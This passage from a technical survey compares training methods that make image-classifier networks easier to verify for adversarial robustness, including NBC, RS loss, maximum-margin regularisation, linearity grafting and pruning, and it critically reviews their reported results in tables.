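At ε = 0.3, NBC kept its lead on the small networks, with 60.1% and 47.4% of images proved robust, compared with at most 35.5% and 13.3% for the other methods. On the large network, α,β-CROWN proved no images robust for any of the four methods. Mean times were between 106 and 109 seconds, below the time limit because the verifier found some counterexamples quickly. Yet 52.5% of the neurons in the large NBC network were stable, compared with at most 0.1% for the other methods. That still left almost 23,000 unstable ReLUs. Liu and colleagues expect the higher share of stable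 neurons to help under a longer time limit, but they report no such run.

The RS baseline looks weak. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues used RS loss to prove 80.7% of MNIST images robust at ε = 0.3, on a network with the same depth and width as the small ones here. Liu and colleagues' RS networks reached 7.0% and 3.9%, and their NBC networks also fell well short of the 2018 result. They took the hyperparameters from the original paper, but Xiao and colleagues had also used ℓ1 regularisation and pruned small weights, which may explain part of the gap. The table therefore shows that NBC beats one implementation of RS loss, but not the best RS result.

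Liu and colleagues also conclude that NBC keeps networks verifiable across different radii. They tested only radii at or below the training radius, which is easier because a neuron that is stable over a region is also stable over any smaller region inside it. Tjeng and colleagues tested larger radii on other networks, which were trained for ε = 0.1. The number of unstable ReLUs rose with the radius in every network, and in one it jumped at radii just above 0.1.

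### Combining NBC with other methods

On the large MNIST network, RS loss and NBC worked much better together than separately. The network was trained for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) with RS loss, then 200 with both. α,β-CROWN proved 88.5% of images robust at ε = 0.2 and 38.9% at ε = 0.3, compared with 0% for either method alone. Standard accuracy was only 0.5 points lower than with RS loss alone.

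Other combinations lost more accuracy. Adding NBC to the three rival methods lowered standard accuracy by 0.1 to 5.7 points on MNIST and by 2.9 to 13.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format. On CIFAR-10, the effect ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 5.4. With PGD training on the small MNIST network with 5×5 filters, adding NBC raised the share of stable neurons at ε = 0.3 by 39.5 points, but the share of images proved robust fell slightly. Accuracy under attack fell by 21.6 points, so there were fewer true robustness properties to prove.

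Lost robustness doesn't account for every such case. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.3, the same small layout had 57.4% stable neurons with NBC and 12.6% with RS loss, and the two networks did about equally well under attack. Yet α,β-CROWN proved 17.4% of images robust for NBC and 30.0% for RS loss. The share of stable neurons therefore seems to be a poor substitute for running the verifier.

### CIFAR-10 at equal accuracy

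With default settings on CIFAR-10, NBC networks were 4 to 15 points less accurate than networks trained with the other methods, which makes their verification times hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an ordinarily trained network with each method and adjusted the settings until the accuracies nearly matched. They used ε = 2/255 for both training and verification, and ran the verifier on 200 images with a limit of 180 seconds. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust. A dash means the method didn't reach that accuracy range.

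| Network | Standard accuracy | NBC | RS loss | TRADES | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69–70% | 46.0 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| Medium | 74–75% | 45.5 | 41.5 | 35.0 | 28.5 |
| Large | 77–78% | 25.6 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Small | 75–76% | 33.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Medium | 79–80% | 12.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Large | 83–84% | 1.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

In the first row, NBC leads RS loss by three images, too few to mean much for a single training run. The advantage on the large network is much clearer, at 51 images against 5. In the last three rows, PGD attacks failed on 56% to 61% of images for NBC and only 26% to 30% for RS loss, so part of the gap comes from a difference in robustness.

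Raising β eventually stops increasing the share of images proved robust. On 50 test cases for the small CIFAR-10 network, going from β = 3 to β = 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 61% to 74% and roughly halved the verification time on images without a counterexample. But the share proved robust fell from 34% to 32%, and standard accuracy from 70% to 66%.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest switch

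Maximum-margin regularisation (MMR) comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches. The set of inputs around x with the same on/off pattern is called its linear region. Within it, each pre-activation has the form zⱼ = Vⱼ·x + aⱼ, and one forward pass is enough to compute all the Vⱼ and aⱼ. If every pixel may change by up to d, then zⱼ can change by at most d times the sum of the absolute entries of Vⱼ, written ‖Vⱼ‖₁. The distance at which neuron j would switch is therefore

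dⱼ = |zⱼ| / ‖Vⱼ‖₁.

The smallest of these, d_B, is the exact distance from x to the edge of its linear region. A similar formula gives d_D, the distance at which a wrong label would overtake the correct one if the network stayed linear: the gap between the two scores, divided by the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their gradients, minimised over the wrong labels. The regulariser is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

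Each term decreases linearly with its distance until the distance reaches its target γ, beyond which the term is zero. Croce and colleagues set both targets between 1.5ε and 2ε.

In the small network from earlier, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), the ReLUs switch at −0.5 and 0. At x = 0.3, the distances to these points are 0.8 and 0.3, so d_B = 0.3, and a target of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.25. For any ε below 0.3, both ReLUs are stable and the verifier needs no split.

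d_B guarantees that no ReLU switches at any smaller distance from the input, which agreement between two sampled points does not. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is also the exact size of the smallest successful attack, and no solver is needed to find it. MMR also avoids two weaknesses of RS loss. MMR's slope doesn't vanish for neurons far from their target, and rescaling a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change the distance, because zⱼ and ‖Vⱼ‖₁ change by the same factor.

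The guarantee covers only the nearest switch. Beyond it the linear formulas change, so the distances of the other neurons become estimates. A verifier still benefits if most of those neurons are far from switching, so Croce and colleagues average the first term over many of the neurons closest to switching. They start with 10% of all hidden neurons and end with 2%. They average the second term over the labels.

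### How MMR networks fared with a MILP verifier

Croce and colleagues ran Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes and timed out on nearly every image. With MMR training, it took between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on the weight of the regulariser, and decided at least 99.3% of images. The largest speedup was 51-fold, which is an underestimate because of the timeouts. However, the ordinary network had no robustness training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of larger linear regions.

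The accuracy results allow a fairer comparison. Each cell in the table below gives standard accuracy followed by verified accuracy, in percent, for small convolutional networks. An image counted as proved if either the MILP verifier or a faster incomplete method succeeded. The RS figures come from Xiao and colleagues, who used the full test sets.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
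|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.2, 0 | 73.0, 11.5 |
| RS loss with adversarial | 98.7, 94.3 | 61.1, 45.9 |
| MMR | 98.4, 94.0 | 65.4, 39.0 |
| MMR with adversarial | 98.8, 96.4 | 64.6, 45.8 |
| Certified | 98.7, 95.6 | 61.1, 52.0 |

MMR combined with adversarial training matched RS loss on CIFAR-10 in verified accuracy and beat it by 3.5 points in standard accuracy. Its standard accuracy was still 8 points lower than with adversarial training alone, and certified training produced networks that could be proved robust on more images.

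The evidence favours MMR on accuracy more than on ease of verification. Croce and colleagues conclude that their MMR networks are also easier to verify than those trained with RS loss, because on MNIST they found no gap between the share of images that resisted attack and the share proved robust, while the RS network had a gap of 0.8 points. But for the RS network they counted only counterexamples found by PGD attacks, while for their own they also counted those found by the MILP verifier. Xiao and colleagues' verifier had left only 0.05% of images undecided for the RS network. On CIFAR-10 the gap was larger for MMR, at 6.3 points against 4.0 for RS.

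Larger linear regions may not be the only cause of the speedup, since MMR also produced very sparse filters, which Croce and colleagues think matter for fast MILP solving. They also checked that the first term of the regulariser is needed. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, a fully connected MNIST network trained with both terms had a mean proven radius of 0.69. Training with only the d_D term gave 0.35, although the mean perturbation needed for a successful attack was the same. The proven radii come from an incomplete verifier because the MILP verifier timed out on almost every image under this norm.

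### Later work

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) extends MMR by enlarging linear regions under two norms at once, which yields guarantees for all the norms between them. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) also expands the region in which a network is provably linear, but does so to stabilise the network's derivatives, which people use to explain predictions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) proves that the density of linear regions near the data limits how much a network's output can vary there.

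The closest method from 2026, Tsay's, uses computed bounds again. It penalises the distance between zero and the nearer bound. Like MMR, the penalty is piecewise linear, but it measures distance in units of the pre-activation, so rescaling a neuron's weights can lower the penalty. Bounds suit Tsay's problems better, because those problems span the network's entire input range, and the linear region around any one point covers little of it.

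*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) avoids layer-by-layer propagation by restricting the network to mixed-monotone functions, not by stabilising its neurons. Such a function can be rewritten to take two copies of its input, so that it never decreases as the first copy increases and never increases as the second does. Evaluating the rewritten function at the corners of a region then bounds the network's output. The training loss penalises the width of the resulting interval. On both benchmarks, the interval matched the range of sampled outputs at a penalty weight of 0.05. Larger weights could narrow it further only by flattening the function, which lowered accuracy.

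## What happens when unstable neurons are shifted, removed or made linear?

RS loss, NBC and MMR add a penalty to the training loss, and gradient descent determines which neurons become stable. Other methods select particular neurons and edit them directly. ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU with zero or with the identity function, which passes its input through unchanged. Bias shaping shifts the ReLU's input until it no longer crosses zero, stable pruning deletes the neuron, and linearity grafting replaces the ReLU with a straight line. Each edit immediately removes the neuron's instability but also changes the network's function, so most of these methods then train the network further to recover the lost accuracy.

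### What each edit does to the function

The network from earlier, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), has two unstable neurons for x between −1 and 1. Each edit below removes one of them.

| Edit | New formula for y | y at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Replace ReLU(x + 0.5) with the identity | 0.1 + (x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) | −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 |
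| Raise the bias of ReLU(x + 0.5) by 0.5 | 0.1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | 0.1, 0.6, 1.1, 1.1 |
| Replace ReLU(x) with zero | 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 1.6 |
| Replace ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.5x − 0.25 | 0.35, 0.1, 0.35, 0.85 |

The identity edit makes the property false because y is now negative for x below −0.6. An edit can therefore turn a true property into a false one, which a verifier may then refute quickly.

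The bounds (l, u) limit how much an edit can change a neuron's output. Replacing the ReLU with zero changes it by at most u, and replacing it with the identity by at most −l. Bias shaping changes it by at most the distance from zero to the nearer bound. Replacing the ReLU with a line through the middle of the relaxation's triangle changes it by at most −l·u/(2(u − l)), which is less than half the limit for bias shaping. For a ReLU with bounds (−1, 1), the largest error is 1 for zero or the identity and 0.25 for the line.

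A neuron replaced by zero or a linear function is linear in every input region, but a neuron with a shifted bias is still a ReLU, so it can become unstable again in a larger region or after more training.

### ReLU pruning

Xiao and colleagues used the simplest selection rule in 2018, and it needs no bounds:

1. Run every training image through the network and count how often each ReLU is on.
2. If a ReLU is on for fewer than 10% of images, replace it with zero.
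3. If it is off for fewer than 10% of images, replace it with the identity.

Removing a ReLU that is off for every training image does not change the network's output on any of those images. The 10% threshold extends this to ReLUs that rarely switch. On an MNIST network trained adversarially at ε = 0.1, pruning at this threshold did not reduce standard accuracy or accuracy under PGD attack.

ReLU pruning gave a moderate speedup when Xiao and colleagues added it to a network already trained with ℓ1 regularisation and small-weight pruning. The MILP verifier's mean solve time fell from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds, and verified accuracy rose from 89.1% to 91.6%, while standard accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. This network was the control in their MNIST experiment at ε = 0.1, so the 13-fold speedup from RS loss came in addition to the speedup from ReLU pruning.

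The rule counts switches between images, but a verifier has to handle switches within the region around one image. A ReLU that is on for half of the images and off for the rest may be stable around every one of them. Another may be off for every training image but have inputs so close to zero that small perturbations turn it on. ReLU pruning keeps the first ReLU, which adds no verification time, and removes the second, which does. But pruning would also keep a ReLU that is on for half of the images and unstable around all of them.

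### Bias shaping and stable pruning

Xu and colleagues select neurons by their bounds instead. Both of their methods interrupt training at regular intervals, after a fixed number of mini-batches (the small groups of images that each update the weights once). Bias shaping works as follows:

1. Estimate l and u for every neuron.
2. For each unstable neuron, compute the distance from zero to the nearer bound.
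3. Select the few per cent of unstable neurons with the smallest distances.
4. If u is nearer, subtract u from the bias, which turns the neuron always off. If l is nearer, add −l, which turns it always on.
5. Resume training.

Stable pruning uses only the upper bound:

1. Estimate l and u for every neuron.
2. Mask every neuron with u below zero, setting its weights and bias to zero. This changes nothing within the bounds.
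3. Rank the unstable neurons by u and mask the few per cent with the smallest values.
4. Resume training, so that the remaining weights can compensate.

Stable pruning does not remove neurons that are almost always on, because deleting one would remove a signal that later layers rely on. It removes neurons gradually because deleting many at once lowers accuracy by more than training can recover. Conventional neuron pruning, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) applied to verification, removes the neurons that matter least for accuracy, whether or not they are stable.

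A masked neuron outputs zero for every image, so masking, unlike RS loss, can't leave a neuron on for some images and off for others. Bias shaping is almost as inflexible, because each neuron has one bias for all images.

### Six ways to estimate the bounds

All of these methods depend on the bounds used during training. Xu and colleagues tested six estimators for these bounds, two that sample and four that propagate sets.

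| Estimator | How it works |
|---|---|
| SDD | Uses the values that the mini-batch produces anyway |
| SAD | Samples images within the perturbation radius and runs extra forward passes |
| NIP | Ordinary interval bound propagation |
| SIP | Propagates formulas in terms of the input and converts them to numbers only to check stability |
| ALR | Propagates linear upper and lower bounds, using the auto_LiRPA library |
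| ALRo | Same as ALR, but also optimises the slopes of those bounds |

SDD and SAD can miss an unstable neuron, for the same reason that NBC can. The other four never miss one but may count stable neurons as unstable. SIP does this less often than NIP because terms in its formulas can cancel, as in the earlier example where (x + 2) + (−x + 2) reduces to 4. ALR and ALRo give even tighter bounds but take more computation.

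### A test of eighteen combinations

In 2024 Xu and colleagues combined each estimator with RS loss, bias shaping and stable pruning, and compared the 18 resulting combinations with ordinary training. They used three networks: M2 and M6, which classify MNIST digits with two and six layers of 256 neurons, and C3, a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained every network with five random seeds and averaged the results. The study consisted of 1,215 training runs and 36,450 verification runs.

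The three verifiers were α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, the strongest available entries from the 2022 competition. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and 300 seconds. The properties for each network were robustness at 10 images, with five radii per image. Very small or very large radii make the answer easy to find, so Xu and colleagues chose radii close to the point where the best verifier proved about as many properties as it refuted. They found most of the competition's own benchmarks too easy. The radii were 0.012 to 0.020 for MNIST and 0.0018 to 0.0026 for CIFAR-10, about half of one brightness level. Xiao and colleagues had used radii of 0.1 to 0.3 on MNIST, but with networks trained to resist attacks.

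| Network | Best gain in stable neurons without losing accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | over 26 percentage points | RS loss with NIP |
| M6 | 55 percentage points | RS loss with SIP |
| C3 | about 1 percentage point | Stable pruning |

C3 gained so little because nearly all of its neurons were already stable, which may be partly due to the tiny radius. On M2, bias shaping raised the share of stable neurons by another 7 percentage points but lowered standard accuracy by just over one point.

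Verifiers usually solved more problems when networks had more stable neurons. The best combination of RS loss with an estimator led to 5.92 times as many solved problems as ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. On M2, bias shaping let α,β-CROWN solve 1.67 times as many problems but lowered accuracy by one point. MN-BaB could not improve on M2 and M6 because it had already solved all 50 problems with ordinary training, and it could not run on C3.

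MN-BaB did get faster, though. On M2, RS loss with NIP made it 14 times faster without loss of accuracy, and accepting a loss of about one point raised the best speedup to over 30 times. On M6 the best speedup was about fivefold, with nnenum, and on C3 the gains were modest. The 14-fold figure is the easiest to interpret because MN-BaB finished every problem even on the ordinary network. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues left unfinished runs out of the averages, so a stabilised network's mean time may include hard problems that the verifier never finished on the ordinary network, which would make the speedup look smaller than it is.

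The solved problems include those where the verifier found a counterexample as well as those where it found a proof. The study doesn't report accuracy under attack, so some of the gain could come from networks that became less robust and therefore easier to refute. Its figures measure how often and how fast a verifier reaches an answer, so they are not comparable with verified accuracy.

RS loss generally did best when Xu and colleagues allowed no loss of accuracy, even though they took its weight from the 2018 work and tuned only the other two methods. The best estimator varied between SDD, NIP and SIP. Tighter bounds didn't reliably help, and the tightest made training much slower. On M2, training with RS loss and ALRo took more than five times as long as ordinary training. On C3, RS loss was impractical with either ALR or ALRo. Most other combinations added little training time.

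It is surprising that SDD could compete, since it doesn't consider perturbations. A neuron whose values stay well away from zero across a whole mini-batch may also be stable under perturbations as small as those tested. This is less likely at larger radii, which the study didn't test.

### Replacing a ReLU with a learned line

Zero and the identity are both straight lines, with slopes 0 and 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, let training find the line instead. They start from an adversarially trained network, which usually resists attacks but is hard to verify, and edit it once:

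1. For each neuron, count the images around which it is unstable, using bounds from α,β-CROWN. Rank the neurons by this count and scale the ranks to between 0 and 1, which gives an instability score r_u.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the gradient at their activation, which indicates how much the loss depends on them, and scale these ranks in the same way. This gives a significance score r_s.
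3. Select the neurons with the highest γ·r_u − r_s. Do this in batches, lowering γ from 2 to 0, so that instability dominates the early choices and significance the later ones.
4. Replace each selected ReLU with a·z + b, where every neuron has its own slope a and intercept b.
5. Train the slopes, intercepts and all the other weights for another 100 epochs with adversarial training.

To graft 20% of the neurons, for example, the procedure selects 5% at each of γ = 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. In a CIFAR-10 network with half of its neurons grafted, most slopes ended up between 0.1 and 0.3 and most intercepts near zero, so the grafted neurons were closer to "off" than "on" but still passed on part of their signal.

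Chen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images per network with a limit of 300 seconds. The table compares each network before and after grafting half of its neurons. The radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Mean times exclude images that the network misclassified or on which an attack had already succeeded.

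| Network | Unstable ReLUs (%) | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3 → 5.9 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 97.1 → 92.7 | 0.1 → 82.3 | 262 → 40 |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 10.8 → 3.1 | 89.7 → 78.8 | 75.7 → 63.9 | 16.7 → 57.8 | 218 → 17 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9 → 5.4 | 80.0 → 74.1 | 62.2 → 58.8 | 37.4 → 50.4 | 128 → 39 |
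| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8 → 4.3 | 84.9 → 62.2 | 68.1 → 47.7 | 1.3 → 39.1 | 122 → 43 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 11 layers | 19.9 → 6.0 | 76.7 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 46.1 | 0.8 → 38.1 | 46 → 43 |

On MNIST, grafting made an almost unverifiable network mostly verifiable, while standard accuracy fell by 0.6 points and accuracy under attack by more than 4 points. On CIFAR-10, verification improved just as clearly, but accuracy fell much more. The seven-layer network lost 23 points of standard accuracy and 20 points of accuracy under attack. Before grafting, a network with 17 million parameters was too large for α,β-CROWN to load into 48 GB of memory. Grafting half of its neurons raised verified accuracy to 28.3% but lowered standard accuracy from 90.7% to 62.6%.

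Grafting too many neurons can lower verified accuracy. With 80% of neurons grafted, the four-layer CIFAR-10 network had only 1.9% unstable ReLUs, but its verified accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.4% because the network had become much less accurate. At ε = 8/255, grafting half the neurons in a network with the same layout raised verified accuracy only from 0.3% to 4.7%.

Mean verification times can also mislead. Grafting 30% of the neurons in the residual network raised its verified accuracy from 0.8% to 24.5% (grafting 50% raised it to 38.1%), but the mean time also rose, from 46 to 154 seconds. Chen and colleagues explain that the original network's bounds were so loose that the verifier stopped early without verifying some images, which lowered its mean time.

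The choice of neurons matters. On MNIST, grafting a random half of the neurons gave a verified accuracy of only 12.0%. A comparison on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network shows that the scores don't contribute equally.

| Selection rule | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least significant (−r_s) | 82.4 | 2.1 |
| r_u − r_s | 77.9 | 14.5 |
| 2r_u − r_s | 62.2 | 38.9 |
| γ·r_u − r_s, with γ falling from 2 to 0 | 62.2 | 39.1 |
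| Most unstable (r_u) | 59.4 | 38.7 |

Selecting neurons by instability alone achieves almost the same verified accuracy as the full rule. Also considering significance mainly preserves about 3 points of standard accuracy. Using a falling γ instead of a constant γ = 2 changes the result by only about two images in 1,000.

### Are linear units worth keeping?

Xu and colleagues object to grafting for two reasons. Linear units use computation but cannot represent the non-linear patterns in complex data, so they may waste capacity. Networks that mix ReLUs with linear units also need special treatment, both when they run and when a verifier analyses them.

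Chen and colleagues had examined the question of capacity by using the same selection rule on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network but replacing half of the ReLUs with zero instead of a learned line. Verified accuracy was 48.4% with zeros and 50.4% with lines, and standard accuracy was 73.2% and 74.1%. The lines therefore helped somewhat, but zeros alone provided 11 of the 13 points gained over the network's initial verified accuracy of 37.4%. A zeroed neuron also needs no computation, unlike a grafted one. In the seven-layer layout, the mask that marks grafted neurons raised the training time per batch from 0.076 to 0.123 seconds.

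Linear neurons do require extra verifier support, but this problem is partly avoidable. Chen and colleagues had to extend α,β-CROWN with an activation that can be a ReLU for some neurons and linear for others. In a fully connected layer, an ordinary ReLU that is always on can replace the linear neuron. Because pixel values are bounded, some constant M makes a·z + b + M positive for every possible image. The neuron then computes ReLU(a·z + b + M). This is bias shaping, except that the shift is canceled by subtracting M times the neuron's outgoing weights from the next layer's biases. Convolutional layers are harder to convert because all positions of a filter share weights, while each grafted neuron has its own slope.

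*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects more broadly that training for stability and replacing ReLUs both produce a different network, so the verifier never checks the original. It proposes detecting stable neurons inside the verifier instead. A neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be stable in one branch of the search, where earlier splits have fixed other neurons. This doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, but it can only find stability that the network already has.

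### Choosing neurons by their effect on the bounds

Chen and colleagues' rule favours neurons that matter little for accuracy. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue that such neurons often matter little for verification too. They think grafting works mainly because a linear function needs no relaxation, so the best ReLUs to graft are those whose relaxation loosens later bounds most. Each unstable neuron adds one to the count of unstable neurons, however much it affects later bounds. For example, a neuron with bounds (−1, 2) outputs between 0 and 2, so with an outgoing weight of 3 it can move its successor by up to 6, while one with bounds (−0.1, 0.1) and a weight of 0.5 can move its successor by only 0.05.

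Their weighted interval score for neuron j is the largest value of

|w_jk|·(u_j − l_j)

over a sample of training images and over the neurons k already selected in the next layer. To keep the calculation cheap, the score uses the width of the ReLU's input range, although the output range of an unstable ReLU is narrower. Because the score depends on the next layer, selection runs backwards:

1. In the last hidden layer, select neurons by instability alone.
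2. Move back one layer and find its neurons among the 80% most unstable in the network.
3. Of these, select the 15% with the highest weighted interval scores.
4. Fill the rest of the quota with the most unstable remaining neurons.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the first layer.

Han and Kim justify the score with the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. They try to prove that grafting lowers this constant and that grafting high-scoring neurons lowers it most. However, their proofs instead use the width of the output bounds divided by the width of the input region. Grafting can raise the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere, but replacing the ReLU in the second term with half its input gives ReLU(x) + 0.5x, which has slope 1.5 for positive x.

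The experimental evidence is stronger. Han and Kim re-ran the 2022 method and compared it with their own on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using α,β-CROWN with a 300-second time limit. Each cell lists the 2022 method's result first.

| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 73.5 → 73.2 | 48.1 → 51.6 | 52 → 29 |
| 7 layers | 77.7 → 74.3 | 35.3 → 46.2 | 135 → 65 |
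| 17 million parameters | 78.7 → 79.6 | 9.4 → 32.3 | 270 → 182 |

The largest network improved on every measure. On MNIST, the new method did worse than the old one in verified accuracy, unstable neurons and time. For the four-layer network at ε = 8/255, verified accuracy was 15.7%, compared with the 4.7% that Chen and colleagues reported, and the mean time halved. The new network had slightly more unstable neurons (14.3% against 12.4%), which supports the idea that the looseness each unstable neuron causes matters as well as the number of them. But the new network was also 6 points less accurate, so the two aren't directly comparable.

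In Han and Kim's four-layer network, most of the benefit seems to come from grafting unstable neurons at all, not from the score that ranks them. When they trained the network again, grafting the neurons with the lowest weighted interval scores instead of the highest, verified accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.7%, a difference of three images in 1,000, and standard accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The measured Lipschitz constant rose from 16.6 to 17.5, compared with 66 without grafting.

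Han and Kim also add a penalty on the slope of the triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l). This slope is 0 when u = 0 and 1 when l = 0, so they penalise values near one half. Unlike RS loss, the slope stays the same when training rescales a neuron's weights, because u and l change by the same factor. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, they tried both penalties with both selection rules, each time adding ℓ1 regularisation and pruning small weights.

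| Selection and penalty | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule, RS loss | 77.0 | 41.3 | 6.7 | 104 |
| 2022 rule, slope loss | 75.4 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 76 |
| Weighted interval rule, RS loss | 71.6 | 49.7 | 5.8 | 38 |
| Weighted interval rule, slope loss | 69.1 | 50.6 | 2.9 | 27 |

Verification gets easier with each row, but standard accuracy falls. From the first row to the last, the network gains 9 points of verified accuracy and loses 8 points of standard accuracy, so the newer choices may speed up verification partly by making the network less accurate. Comparing them at matched accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did for NBC, would show how much of the gain remains without that loss.

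## Does pruning weights or neurons speed up verification?

A neuron whose ReLU is replaced with zero can be deleted along with all its weights. Engineers have long pruned networks, or deleted parts of them, to save memory and computing time. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, or whole filters in a convolutional layer. Engineers usually then fine-tune the network, which means training it further to recover lost accuracy.

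### What each kind of pruning removes

Setting a weight to zero removes terms from the MILP's constraints, but an unstable neuron still needs its 0/1 variable. Deleting the neuron removes that variable, the neuron's constraints, and its terms in the next layer's constraints.

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons each, and one output. It has 40 weights and up to ten 0/1 variables. Removing 20% of the weights leaves 32 but still up to ten 0/1 variables, whereas removing one neuron from each hidden layer leaves 28 weights and at most eight 0/1 variables.

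Weight pruning can also affect the 0/1 variables indirectly, because weights determine the bounds. Under IBP, the width of a neuron's range is

u − l = Σ |wᵢ|·(qᵢ − pᵢ),

so setting a weight to zero never widens it. Take a neuron with input a − b + 0.2, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Its bounds are (−0.8, 1.2). Without b they are (0.2, 1.2), so the neuron becomes stable. But a narrower range can also be less stable. If b lies between 0.6 and 0.8, a neuron with input a + b − 0.5 has bounds (0.1, 1.3) and is always on. Without b, its bounds are (−0.5, 0.5).

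Heavy pruning of weights can also remove whole neurons. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights outputs a constant, ReLU(bias). Lastruccio and colleagues multiply this constant by each outgoing weight, add the results to the next layer's biases, and delete the neuron, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Two results that seem to conflict

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues made small MNIST networks much easier to verify without deleting any neurons. They trained them adversarially at ε = 0.1 and added an ℓ1 penalty of 0.00002 times the sum of absolute weights, the largest penalty that didn't hurt accuracy. Then they set all weights smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. Each row below adds one step to the row before it.

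| Training | Limit and images | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Build time (s) | Search time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3,600 s, 100 images | 99.17 | 19.00 | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 |
| With ℓ1 penalty | 120 s, 10,000 images | 99.00 | 82.17 | 505 | 79 | 22.0 |
| With small-weight pruning | 120 s, 10,000 images | 98.99 | 89.13 | 503 | 19 | 11.7 |

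The first network had 30 times as long per image and still reached only 19%, so the different time limits understate the gain in verified accuracy. But they can exaggerate the speedup. With the ℓ1 penalty, 13.8% of images timed out, and those timeouts account for about 17 seconds of the 22-second mean. Under a one-hour limit, the mean could have been as high as 500 seconds. The ℓ1 penalty therefore made the search at least 6 times faster, but the factor of 135 isn't reliable. Accuracy under PGD attack stayed at about 95%, so the networks didn't become easier to fool.

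*Verification of Neural Networks* reported much weaker results for weight pruning in 2020. Its smaller MNIST network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and was trained in the ordinary way. Weight pruning removed the smallest weights after training. Neuron pruning used batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's input and then multiplies it by a learned scale factor. An ℓ1 penalty pushed many of these factors towards zero during training, and the method then deleted the neurons with the smallest factors. Both methods ended by fine-tuning the network.

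The verifiers were Marabou, MIPVerify (the MILP verifier that Xiao and colleagues also used) and ERAN, which combines over-approximation with a MILP solver. Each query used ε = 0.1 and had a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives the number of queries each verifier solved, with either a proof or a counterexample, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the others.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Standard accuracy (%) | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
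|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of weights removed | 112 | 26,448 | 98.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% of weights removed | 112 | 15,869 | 98.3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| About half of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| About three quarters of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
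| Strong penalty, nothing removed | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

MIPVerify solved three times as many queries on the network with 55 neurons as on the one with 90% of its weights removed, even though the 55-neuron network has five times as many weights. On a larger network with 224 hidden neurons, Marabou solved nine queries after 90% of the weights were removed, and the other two verifiers solved none. Reducing that network to 44 neurons let the three verifiers solve 18, 14 and 19 queries, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.3%.

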